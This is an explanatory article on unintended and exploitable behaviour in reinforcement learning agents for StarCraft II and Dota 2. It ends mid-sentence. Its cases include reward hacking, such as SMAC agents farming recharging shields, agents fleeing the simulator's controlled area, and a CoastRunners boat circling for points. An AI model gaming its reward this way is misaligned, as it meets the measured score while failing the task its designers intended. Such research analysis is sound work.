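# Exploitable glitches in reinforcement learning agents that play real-time strategy games

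## The games, the agents and how they are trained

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. Between 2017 and 2019, such agents beat professional players at StarCraft II and Dota 2, two demanding competitive video games. Some of these agents played in ways that no competent human would, such as marching a whole army back and forth for no purpose, and human opponents learned to trigger some of these lapses. A glitch is behaviour that the designers did not intend and that does not help the agent win. It is exploitable if an opponent can deliberately trigger it in game after game and gain an advantage from it.

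### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In a real-time strategy game, players manage an economy and an army simultaneously, without taking turns. Researchers mostly use Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II. In a competitive match, two players each pick one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, technology or soldiers. Spending on workers early gives a player more resources later but a weaker army in the meantime. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro".

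Fog of war covers the parts of the map that a player's units and buildings cannot see. Players have to scout, or send units to look, to learn what the enemy is building, and they have to guess the rest. An army that moves back into the fog could be in any of several places a minute later.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), the post announcing its StarCraft II program, put the average number of legal actions at each time-step at about $10^{26}$. Go offers about 250 moves a turn. StarCraft II has so many actions because each one combines a type of command, any subset of the player's units and a target on the map. DeepMind also compared the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. A fast attack beats a player who has spent everything on workers, a solid defence beats the fast attack, and the player with all the workers outgrows the defender.

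Valve's Dota 2 (2013) is the successor to Defense of the Ancients, a fan-made modification of Blizzard's real-time strategy game Warcraft III. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the other's main structure, the ancient. Each player controls one character, called a hero, while small soldiers called creeps march toward the enemy base on their own. Heroes collect gold, largely from creeps, and use it to buy equipment. Because players don't raise armies or build bases, people usually class Dota 2 separately, as a multiplayer online battle arena. OpenAI (2018), whose bots played it, called it a real-time strategy game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., *Nature*, 2019), the paper on AlphaStar, describes it only as sharing some of the genre's complexities.

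The complexities that the games share matter most for the study of glitches. Dota 2 has fog of war and continuous action, and its games last about 45 minutes. OpenAI's agent made about 20,000 decisions per game, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI trained its bots by the same basic method that DeepMind used, then let large numbers of people try to beat them. Few other agents have faced so many opponents who were looking for a flaw.

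### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, the agent observes the game, acts, observes what follows, and at some point receives a reward, a number that measures how well it has done. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. In *deep* reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network with many layers.

The network implements the **policy**, the trained function that turns what the agent observes and remembers into its next action. Vinyals and colleagues write it, in essence, as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. This is the probability of taking action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything the agent has observed and done so far ($s_t$), where $\theta$ is the network's weights. AlphaStar has 139 million weights and OpenAI Five, the later of OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, has about 159 million. The agent draws its action from these probabilities,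 so it may act differently in the same position. Both networks also carry a memory from one step to the next, without which the agent could not take account of an enemy army once it had moved into the fog.

Both teams updated the weights with an actor-critic method. While the policy learns to act, a second output, the value function, learns to predict future reward. If the outcome after an action is better than predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if it is worse, less likely. This update does not depend on why the action worked.

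**Reward** can be sparse or generous. AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, at the end of a game of several thousand actions, along with smaller payments in some training games for following the build order of a human player. OpenAI paid its Dota 2 agents as they went along, for wealth, kills and "last hits" (killing blows on creeps), and subtracted the average reward of the opposing team. Its agents learned to maximise the expected value of

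$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. OpenAI Five took 7.5 decisions a second. With $\gamma = 0.998$, the value at the start of its 2018 training run, a reward 46 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one. OpenAI raised $\gamma$ to 0.9997 over the run, which stretched the 46 seconds to five minutes. AlphaStar's reward had no such discount.

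The intermediate rewards helped considerably. In one experiment, OpenAI trained its earlier one-against-one bot only on winning and losing. The bot learned about ten times more slowly than the version with the fuller reward and reached a semi-professional level, well below that version. The drawback of the fuller reward is that it trains the agent to achieve a list of things that usually go with victory, rather than victory itself.

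The agent learns through **self-play**, in games against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent is never far too strong or too weak, even on the first day. OpenAI Five started from random weights, and in its first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. Within hours they were collecting gold from creeps, and within days they had picked up the basic strategies of human players. To avoid what OpenAI called "strategy collapse", the agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. By April 2019, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019).

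Starting from random play works less well in StarCraft II. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops might do better with flying units, but only after a precise sequence of thousands of steps to build and use them, and every clumsy attempt along the way loses games. DeepMind addressed this with **imitation learning**, in which the network first learns to predict what a human would do. Vinyals and colleagues trained the network on 971,000 recorded games (replays) by players in the top 22%, and it was better than 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning. During the later self-play, they penalised the agent for departing from the imitated policy so that it kept human ways of playing. OpenAI used no human games for its Dota 2 bots.

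A **frozen agent** is one whose network weights no longer change. In self-play training, the older copies that an agent practises against are frozen. Vinyals and colleagues also tested frozen snapshots of AlphaStar, taken at three points in its training, against people. A frozen agent can still remember events within a game and respond to an attack it saw a minute ago, but it carries nothing into the next game. After losing to a trick, it plays the next game with the same policy, whereas a human would probably be ready for the trick.

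### The agents and their results

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played a reduced form of the game with one hero on each side, which some tournaments also use. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot had its first results in a simple setting in March 2017 and barely won a game against a semi-professional tester on 8 July. A month later it beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0, then Sumail, whom OpenAI rated the top one-against-one player, 6–0, and on 11 August the former world champion Dendi, 2–0. OpenAI kept changing the bot during that week, so these results come from several successive versions.

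OpenAI Five played Dota 2 five against five, with a replica of one network controlling each hero. OpenAI presented it in June 2018, when it had begun to beat amateur teams. That August it lost to professionals at The International, the game's world championship. After eight times as much training computation, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then retired it from competition, apart from a four-day trial in which the public could play against it. The match against OG used a restricted version of the game. Berner and colleagues supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts, rather than the policy, made some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought equipment.

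AlphaStar exists in two versions, which are often confused. DeepMind announced the earlier one in January 2019, after test matches the month before against two Team Liquid professionals. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then, on 19 December 2018, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. The match conditions matter when interpreting this 10–0 record. This version played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. TLO is a professional Zerg player and so was not playing his usual race, though MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. The agent also read the positions of all visible units directly from the game, while a human has to move a camera and sees one screenful at a time. It issued fewer commands per minute on average than either man (about 280, against 390 for MaNa), but DeepMind later clarified that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'.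 DeepMind also used several agents, drawn without replacement from a mixture of the best strategies found in training, so neither player could rely on meeting the same one again. A prototype that had to use a camera lost a follow-up game to MaNa.

The *Nature* paper describes the later version. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper in October, this version used a camera view, had a tighter limit on its rate of actions (22 in any five seconds) and played all three races. DeepMind trained it for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which were there to find flaws in the others. It then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, Blizzard's public matchmaking service, and reached Grandmaster, the highest of the seven human leagues, with each race. That put it above 99.8% of ranked players. The ranking reflects average strength against opponents who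 mostly did not know they were playing an AI.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark on which researchers compare training methods. It leaves out the game's economy and tests only micro, the control of individual units, in small battles. According to *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on its successor, the original set has 14 scenarios, and a separate learning agent with a limited field of view controls each unit. In one scenario, three stalkers, which shoot, must keep backing away from five zealots, which have to get close to strike. In another, six zealots must plug a narrow corridor against twenty-four zerglings. The enemy is always the game's built-in AI, so the agents learn to cooperate against an opponent that does not learn. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) gives the reward in its SMAC experiments as the damage done to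 the enemy at each step, plus 10 for a kill and 200 for winning the battle.

### StarCraft II agents in 2025 and 2026

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are now seven years old, and similar agents have followed them. *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions DI-star, which runs on a home computer, and ROA-Star, which refines AlphaStar's training and did well in tests against professionals. Self-play also remains a normal way to train agents for smaller strategy games. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the learner practises against scripted bots, one strong fixed policy and up to eight frozen snapshots of itself, which is a smaller version of the older designs.

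Much of the recent work on StarCraft II, however, uses large language models, which read a text description of the game and choose among commands. These models are slow for real-time play, so *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games for such models, pauses the game while the model chooses its move. Ma, Xu and colleagues have the model advise a human player and leave the execution to a conventional program. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, which sets goals every minute or so, and a faster model that picks individual commands. Without training either model for the task, the system won both of its games against the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat, but it lost 98 of 105 small battles of the SMAC type. Two games are too few to establish a win rate, and the result is modest compared with those of older agents.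 The January 2019 AlphaStar beat the built-in "Elite" AI in 95% of games after training by imitation alone.

In a different approach, a language model writes a program that plays the game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents an empty file and access to the game, then tested the finished programs, which play without running a model. GPT-6 Astra's three programs for the Elite level won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games each. Another three won 16, 5 and 12 against the hardest built-in AI, which cheats. The opponents were again built-in AIs, so these scores cannot be compared with a record against professionals.

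Armies can also move aimlessly in the newer designs. Huang and Xiao describe a program that nearly ran out of time in a game it was winning because its army, while "attacking", had no record of where any enemy building stood and wandered. Ma and colleagues added the planner to JEV-Star partly because a controller that chooses one action at a time can swing between attack and retreat without finishing either. To prevent this, they gave the army one threshold for starting an attack, a different one for breaking it off, and a minimum time to stick to its decision.

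## What counts as a glitch, a weakness or an exploit

An army that wanders around the map may be following a badly trained policy, collecting reward for the wrong thing, or responding to a fault in the game. It may also be doing something useful that human players have not thought of. These causes need different fixes, and an opponent can exploit only some of them.

A **glitch** must be both unintended and unhelpful for winning, because self-play regularly produces good moves that nobody intended. A **weakness** is a kind of situation in which the agent plays much worse than its general strength would suggest, whether or not its play looks odd. An **exploit** is a procedure that an opponent can use in game after game to bring about such a situation and take advantage of it. A mistake is a one-off error if it does not become more frequent when someone sets up the same kind of situation again.

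Some faults lie outside the agent. A **game bug** is a fault in the game or simulator. **Reward hacking** means scoring highly on the reward as written while failing the task the designers intended. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, use "reward hacking" more broadly, for agents that exploit a flawed environment as well as a flawed reward. They accept that the boundary between the two kinds of flaw is fuzzy. The distinction is still useful because designers can usually fix a flawed reward by changing the reward, whereas a flawed environment usually requires a change to the simulator.

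### Where the fault lies and who profits

Two questions separate most cases. Where does the fault lie, and who profits from it?

| Where the fault lies | Who profits | Name | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Nobody yet | Glitch | An army marches back and forth and no enemy takes advantage |
| The agent | Its opponent | Weakness, triggered by an exploit | MaNa's harassment of AlphaStar |
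| The reward | The agent, in reward but not in wins | Reward hacking | Agents prolong a fight to earn more damage reward |
| The game or simulator | The agent or its opponent | Use of a game bug | Agents get other software to fight for them |
| Nowhere | The agent | Good play, however odd | A hero casts a spell from where the enemy cannot see it |

A case can change rows over time. Suppose a badly written reward teaches an agent to chase damaged units too far. During training, the fault is in the reward. Once the designers freeze the agent and release it to play people, it no longer receives rewards, but the habit remains in its policy. If an opponent learns to lure the army away with a damaged unit, the agent has a weakness, and correcting the reward will not help until someone retrains it.

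It also matters who uses a game bug. If a human beats an agent with a bug that would also beat any human player, the win shows very little about the agent.

The word "exploit" causes confusion because writers use it both for what agents do and for what people do to agents. Dharna and colleagues write about agents that exploit rewards and simulators. In its 2017 account of the one-against-one Dota 2 bot, OpenAI used the heading "Bot exploits" for tricks that people used to beat the bot.

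Sometimes a learned agent exploits a weakness in the hand-written script that controls its enemy. *SMAC-Hard* (2024), which proposes a harder version of the SMAC battles, argues that the default enemy plays with too little variety, so learning agents overfit to it and "exploit unintended vulnerabilities". *JaxMARL* (2023), a collection of environments for training several agents at once, calls the built-in enemy in SMACv2 "exploitable". That enemy always targets the nearest unit, so it can switch back and forth between two units that are about equally close.

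### The recharging shields in SMAC

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* states that the overall goal of its SMAC benchmark is the highest possible win rate, but the default reward also gives points for damage and kills. A simpler option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested a training method called MA-Trace on all 14 SMAC scenarios, describes learning from wins and losses alone as prohibitively hard in most of them.

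Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, rebuilt the benchmark without the StarCraft II software and spelled out its default reward. In symbols, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = 20 \cdot \frac{D_t + 10K_t + 200W_t}{H + 10N + 200}.$$

Here $D_t$ is the number of health and shield points the enemy loses in step $t$, $K_t$ is the number of enemy units killed, and $W_t$ is 1 if the agents win the battle and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the enemy's total health and shields at the start, and $N$ is the number of enemy units. If nothing regenerates, killing every enemy earns exactly 20 points over the whole battle.

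Protoss units, however, have shields that recharge after a period without damage. The agents can shoot a shield down, let it recharge and shoot it down again, and $D_t$ counts the same points each time. The total can therefore exceed 20, as Michalski and colleagues note. Shooting down 200 recharged points adds as much reward as the bonus for winning.

SMAC agents learned to do this. Mikayel Samvelyan, the benchmark's lead author, told Dharna and colleagues that agents repeatedly damaged Protoss units, passed up chances to kill them and let their shields recover. He was speaking from memory and gave no numbers, but the MA-Trace experiments support his account. In the scenario where three stalkers have to keep away from five zealots, the agents won almost every battle after a short period of training. With more training, their average total reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and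 became unstable. This was the only one of the 14 scenarios that MA-Trace failed to master. The agents had already been winning, so lack of skill does not explain the decline.

The code may have made matters worse. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on another training method, reports that the default reward takes the absolute value of the change in enemy health and shields, together with the bonus for kills. This was meant to keep the reward from going negative when a shield recharges, but it rewards the agents for the recharge instead. If the enemy regains ten shield points in a step when nobody hits it, the agents earn as much as they would for ten points of damage. The paper suggests that this could harm learning. In its experiments, two standard methods performed about the same on most maps without the absolute value and better on some, which is consistent with harm but doesn't prove it.

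Dharna and colleagues say the shield exploit was patched but do not explain how. The patch cannot have closed the loophole completely, because the MA-Trace result came two years after the benchmark's release and Michalski and colleagues still described the default reward as open to the exploit in 2023. SMAC's designers encourage everyone to use the default reward so that results are comparable, which gives researchers a reason not to fix it themselves.

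A fault in the reward lets the agents gain more reward by keeping their enemies alive, even when this loses them the battle. SMAC counts a battle that reaches the time limit as a defeat, so a team that does this for too long loses. The behaviour is also a glitch, since the designers did not intend it and it does not help the agents win.

### The agents that left the controlled area

Jakob Foerster, another SMAC author, described a different case to Dharna and colleagues. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". Outside it, the simulator handed the units back to StarCraft II's built-in AI, which was fairly competent and fought the battle for them. The designers then changed how the simulator handled the boundary so that the built-in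 AI could not take over the units.

It is unclear when this happened. Dharna and colleagues say it followed the shield patch, but Foerster places it in the first experiments, "without reward shaping", meaning without extra rewards for intermediate achievements such as damage. Agents without those rewards would have had no reason to farm shields, so the two cases may come from separate experiments rather than from one set of agents that changed tricks. Foerster's account is the only evidence for this case, whereas the shield cycle also appeared independently in the MA-Trace experiments.

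The win rate would not have revealed this fault. If the reward counted only wins and losses, as Foerster's description suggests, it was rising because the team was winning more often. Since leaving the area helped the agents win, it counts here as the use of a game bug rather than a glitch. The bug was in the simulator that Samvelyan and his colleagues had built around StarCraft II. The designers objected because the agents had learned only to leave the area, and they wanted to study how agents learn to cooperate in battle.

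Dharna and colleagues classify the case by how it was fixed. They count it as a flaw in the environment because the designers changed the simulator, and say they would have counted it as a flaw in the reward if the designers had penalised the agents for leaving. This makes the classification depend on a later decision, and it gives no clear answer when researchers do both. In another of their examples, a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding agents picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, and the researchers responded by enclosing the playing area and penalising agents that left it. It is better to classify a flaw by which part did not work as it should have. In SMAC, that part was the simulator, because it did not keep the agents in control for the whole battle.

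The released benchmark further limits help from the built-in AI. StarCraft II units normally attack nearby enemies without an order. According to the documentation for WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's public code, the learning agents control special units that never start attacking automatically, so the agents have to learn to give the order themselves.

### Odd play that wins

OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot could cast a damaging spell called a raze. After losing to the bot, the professional player Sumail pointed out that it had learned to cast razes from places where its enemy could not see it. Dota 2 has an item called a magic wand, which gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view and can later turn its charges into health. A raze from out of sight gives the wand no charge. Someone who did not know this rule could easily mistake the bot's behavior for bad positioning. OpenAI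 had not known about the rule before the bot used it.

The bot may have found the trick because it had begun facing magic wands in training. Earlier that week the professional player Pajkatt had beaten it after buying a wand early, and OpenAI had added his item choices to the training games. But OpenAI does not make this connection, and the timing alone cannot confirm it. Either way, the behaviour was unintended and useful, so it was not a glitch. The rule was also a working part of the game that human players could use.

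The second case from that week is harder to classify. OpenAI tested the bot's latest version on Wednesday 9 August 2017, about three hours before it was due to face Arteezy. The bot lost a lot of health in the first wave, when the first groups of creeps meet. The team considered going back to an older version, but then noticed that the bot played extremely well after that wave, and concluded that it was baiting the other bots into attacking too aggressively. They kept the new version but had Monday's bot play the first wave, and finished combining the two twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

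Giving up health therefore gained the bot more than it lost, at least against other bots. OpenAI published no win rates with and without the tactic, and because Monday's bot played the first wave, nobody learned whether it would have worked on Arteezy. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the tactic and stopped using it. A bot that gives up health in the first wave gets little or nothing in return against an opponent that knows the counter. An opening that was good play can therefore become a weakness within a few days as opponents improve.

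A similar example comes from the SMAC scenario with six zealots against twenty-four zerglings. The designers expected the zealots to block the narrow passage. Instead, the MA-Trace agents sent one or two zealots to draw most of the enemy away and die, while the others hid in a corner. The zerglings then moved to the far side of the map and waited, and the hidden zealots attacked from behind and killed them one by one. The method mastered this scenario, even though sending a unit off to die alone looks like a blunder.

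The plan may work because SMAC's scripted AI, as *JaxMARL* describes it, heads for a fixed place, attacks whatever it meets on the way and often does not chase units that run. A human controlling the zerglings would probably look for the missing zealots. The strategy is sound against the only opponent SMAC provides, but nobody knows how it would do against a better one.

Experts can misjudge odd play because they have learned that certain moves are usually made by poor players. Noam Brown, who developed the poker program Libratus, told an interviewer that it sometimes bet about $10,000 into a pot of about $100. Top players had largely ignored such bets, which they associated with weak opponents, but began to use them after losing to Libratus in 2017.

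### A test for glitches, and its threshold

Since strangeness alone does not make a glitch, a better test is whether the behaviour costs the agent wins against some feasible opponent. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\pi'$ the same policy with ordinary play in place of the suspect behaviour. If $W(\pi, o)$ is the probability that $\pi$ beats opponent $o$, then the behaviour costs the agent

$$c(o) = W(\pi', o) - W(\pi, o).$$

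A feasible opponent plays by the rules, acts no faster than the match allows, and cannot see anything the fog of war hides, such as the agent's army positions. It may study the agent for months beforehand.

An agent that marches its army back and forth may suffer no harm against an opponent who stays at home, but it could lose to one who attacks while the army is too far away to defend. The marching is then a glitch even if no opponent has yet exploited it. Some habits, such as sending an idle worker in circles, might be harmless against every opponent. They fit the wording of the definition, but there is little reason to repair them.

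In practice, $\pi'$ is hard to obtain because nobody can simply cut one habit out of a neural network. OpenAI came close when it replaced its bot's play in the first wave and left the rest alone. Playing both versions against the same opponents would have shown how much the bait hurt the bot's results, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

One objection to this test is that it would count every agent as full of glitches, which would make the word useless. No one has a perfect policy for StarCraft II or Dota 2, so every agent presumably does something that makes it win less often against some opponent.

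The objection is right that imperfect policies can be exploited, but rock-paper-scissors shows that some lose far more than others. A player who chooses each move with equal probability cannot be beaten on average. If a player instead chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and draws 30%, which is a score of 55% if a draw counts as half a win. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to the same opponent.

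The answer, then, is to set a threshold relative to the agent's general strength. Rating systems provide a natural scale. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

An agent rated 400 Elo points above its opponent should score about 91%. If the weaker opponent scores 50% by using a particular trick, the agent is playing 400 points below its usual strength in those games, and it is reasonable to call that a weakness. If an equally rated opponent scores 55% with a particular opening, the agent is playing about 35 points below its usual strength, which is ordinary imperfection.

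Rating points also work better than percentages for very strong agents. If an agent's win rate drops from 99.9% to 95%, a difference of only about five percentage points, it loses fifty times as often and its level of play falls by about 690 rating points.

Any exact threshold between ordinary imperfection and an exploitable weakness is partly arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before they look at the results and use the same one for every agent they compare. The formal measure of exploitability gives every policy a number without setting a threshold, so it doesn't separate the two.

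The comparison also depends on which opponents the agent's rating is based on. Most of AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net did not know they were playing an AI, so they had little reason to look for tricks that work only against one. A professional who beats such an agent may have found a weakness or may simply have played better. To tell which, it helps to know how the same professional does without the trick, or whether a much weaker player can win with it.

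## How training produces behaviour that nobody intended

A glitch gets into a policy, or stays there, through the same updates that make the agent strong. In its simplest form, the average update to the weights (the policy gradient) is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the training games reach situation $s$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better the agent does after action $a$ than on average from $s$. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make $a$ more likely. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used more elaborate versions with the same elements.

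Each ingredient can cause unintended behaviour. If $d(s)$ is zero, the agent learns nothing about that situation. If the reward ignores waste or favours the wrong thing, so does $A(s,a)$. Because every situation shares the same weights, training on one also changes what the agent does in others. Imitation and the interface also affect behaviour, because imitation supplies the starting weights and the interface determines what the agent can do and when.

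### Situations that training never reaches

A policy produces an action in every situation, including those that never came up in training. In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself, so it never practises countering a tactic that no copy tries. It can also forget a counter it has learned. Once every copy can counter a tactic, the tactic stops working, the copies stop using it, and they no longer practise the counter.

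*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a tactic that the agent had apparently never met in training. The agent played a fighting game in which players knock each other off a platform. After two weeks of self-play, it did well against every professional willing to face it at two major tournaments. Then one player crouched at the edge of the stage, and the agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. The cause was probably a gap in training, because two copies of a strong agent have little reason to crouch there. Only a count of such positions in the training games could confirm this.

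The evidence for forgetting is better, and it comes from StarCraft II itself. Vinyals and colleagues compared pure self-play with a mixture that also included games against past versions, using one map and one pairing of races. The two methods produced agents with similar Elo ratings, 1,519 and 1,540, but the agents differed much more in how well they performed against their past versions. Each agent's worst win rate against any past version, averaged over training, was 46% for pure self-play and 71% for the mixture. This measure covers only strategies that some earlier version had used, so it can't show whether an agent is vulnerable to tactics that no version ever found.

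A recent agent for a simpler strategy game may show the same effect. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained to play Generals.io, in which two players expand across a grid under fog of war and try to capture each other's general. The agent practised only against its current self. Against humans, the researchers used a running average of its weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds, partly because they expected the average to retain replies to opponents that the latest version no longer met. After the early rounds, the averaged version was 65 Elo stronger than the latest one. This fits their explanation, which they call an intuition, but averaging also smooths out abrupt changes from single updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

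### A reward that is indifferent to waste

Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, said in January 2019 that most of its agents had no incentive to win quickly, because the main reward was the same for a late win as for an early one.

Suppose an army can go straight to a battle (action $a$) or march away and back first (action $b$), and the agent will win 99% of its games either way. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the average final reward after taking $a$ in situation $s$. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, both actions are worth $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. If training moves a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from the detour to the direct route, the expected reward changes by

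$$\varepsilon\,[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\,] = 0.$$

The reward therefore doesn't train the agent to stop taking the detour. If these are the only two actions, both advantages are zero and so is the expected update. Single games still change the weights, because a win is 0.02 better than predicted and a loss is 1.98 worse. These changes average out, since $0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.01 \times 1.98$, but the agent's preference between the two routes can drift at random.

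The result is less neutral if there is also a bad third option, such as abandoning the battle. Networks usually give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which a higher score means a higher probability. If the update acts on these scores directly, the average change in the score of action $a$ is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)A(s,a)$. The direct route and the detour now share the same positive advantage $A$, so the gap between their scores changes in proportion to

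$$A\,[\,\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(b \mid s)\,].$$

Training makes the route the agent already takes more often even more common relative to the other. If the agent already tended to take the detour, training can strengthen that tendency while teaching the agent not to abandon the battle.

A real detour usually lowers an agent's chance of winning, but the drop may be too small to learn from. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If a detour cuts the chance of winning from 99% to 98.9%, the average result falls by 0.002, while the results of single games have a standard deviation of about 0.2. An agent learning from final results alone would need about 20,000 games with each choice for the difference to equal its standard error. AlphaStar played millions of games, but few would have passed through any one situation. In StarCraft II, it is also common for two actions to have exactly the same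 value. Vinyals and colleagues note that different actions can produce identical behaviour, as when a player repeats an order that a unit is already following.

Discounting future rewards makes a direct win worth more than the same win after a detour. At OpenAI Five's final discount factor of 0.9997 per decision, a ten-second detour lowers the present value of the win by about 2%.

The clearest evidence comes from board games. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) examined how AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games, plays Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero chooses moves by search, but it too evaluates them only by the chance of winning. When it rated all its options highly, it often made moves that needlessly lengthened the game. In one position it could have won immediately, but every available move had an estimated value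 above 0.99, so the search barely favoured the quickest win. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) reports similar trouble in a tiny game where two kings race across a 3-by-9 board. A standard version of AlphaZero had difficulty learning to win quickly when several moves led to a win.

Straka and colleagues provide evidence closer to the genre. Their agent also learned only from wins and losses, and many of its training samples came from positions where the game was already decided and the advantages were near zero. The agent learned about as much from each frame of play when they discarded the three quarters of samples with advantages closest to zero.

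Indifference can also keep an agent from winning. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that its agent often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker piece. Against people, the agent drew some games it could have won. Since a draw is worth less than a win, indifference alone cannot explain these results, but a distant deadline might. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making progress on each move. With 200 moves left before a draw, it fails to make progress only about 0.004% of the time, so waiting a few moves makes almost no difference. With 40 moves left, it fails 13% of the time. The agent therefore has little reason to act until the deadline is near, perhaps in positions that it has rarely practised. One of the developers' two remedies fits this account, because it changed the agent's input so that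 the draw appeared closer than it was.

AlphaStar's neutral reward is documented, but any claim that it preserved a particular habit is an inference from the mathematics and from these other games.

### Habits copied from human players

Professional StarCraft players issue many commands that do nothing, partly to keep their hands moving at speed. Agents trained by imitation learning copy these commands, although they have no physical need for them. Vinyals said that AlphaStar's agents often repeated move commands, gave needless orders to workers that were mining, and flickered the camera early in the game, and he attributed these habits to imitation. His statement is good evidence that the habits existed. He was also well placed to judge their cause, but he did not cite an experiment to support his explanation.

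It is less obvious why the habits survived so much self-play afterwards. The penalty for departing from human play probably helped to preserve them. Vinyals and colleagues measured the departure by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If $\pi_h$ is the imitated policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a single situation is

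$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_h(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

When two actions have equal value, the exponential factors cancel, and the agent should choose between them in the same proportions as the imitated players did. The reward therefore does not discourage useless commands copied from those players, and the penalty preserves them. DeepMind also gave its agents a small bonus for varying their choices, which pushes equally good actions towards equal probability but doesn't remove the useless ones. In the later version of AlphaStar, duplicate orders did not count towards the limit on its rate of actions.

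DeepMind had good reasons to keep the penalty. In the same one-map experiments, an agent that only imitated people was rated 936 Elo. Reinforcement learning from that starting point raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and rewards for following human build orders raised it to 1,540. An agent with no human data reached 149. Vinyals also said imitation was the only way his team had found to keep agents from settling on crude early attacks.

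Imitation cannot be the whole story of wasted moves, however. AlphaZero learns without human games, and it dawdled at Hex all the same.

### Incentives that designers add

DeepMind gave some agents in its training league personal objectives, such as building more of a certain unit, to make the league more varied. Vinyals described an agent that received a reward of 1 for a win, or 2 if it had also built at least one Disruptor, a Protoss unit that fires a slow, powerful explosive.

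The bonus changes which strategy is best. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of winning without a Disruptor and $q$ its chance with one. If a loss counts as −1, as in the later AlphaStar, the expected rewards are $2p - 1$ and $3q - 1$. Building the Disruptor gives a higher expected reward whenever $q > \tfrac{2}{3}p$. An agent that could win 80% of its games without one should therefore build it even if this cuts its win rate to 54%.

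The bonus for building Disruptors is documented, but any resulting harm is not. DeepMind chose its final agents by how well they did against the rest of the league, which would tend to eliminate an agent whose play suffered badly from pursuing the bonus. A viewer counted 18 Disruptors in one of the games against the professionals, but the agent needed only one to earn the bonus, so the bonus would not by itself explain the other 17. The behaviour was also useful, because an agent that keeps building Disruptors gives its opponents practice against them that their training would otherwise lack.

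The harm is clearer in other games. Besides SMAC's recharging shields, Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

Both rewards paid repeatedly for the same thing. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each situation a score $\Phi(s)$, such as an estimate of who is ahead, and paying the agent for changes in that score. Without a discount, the extra reward over a game of $T$ steps is

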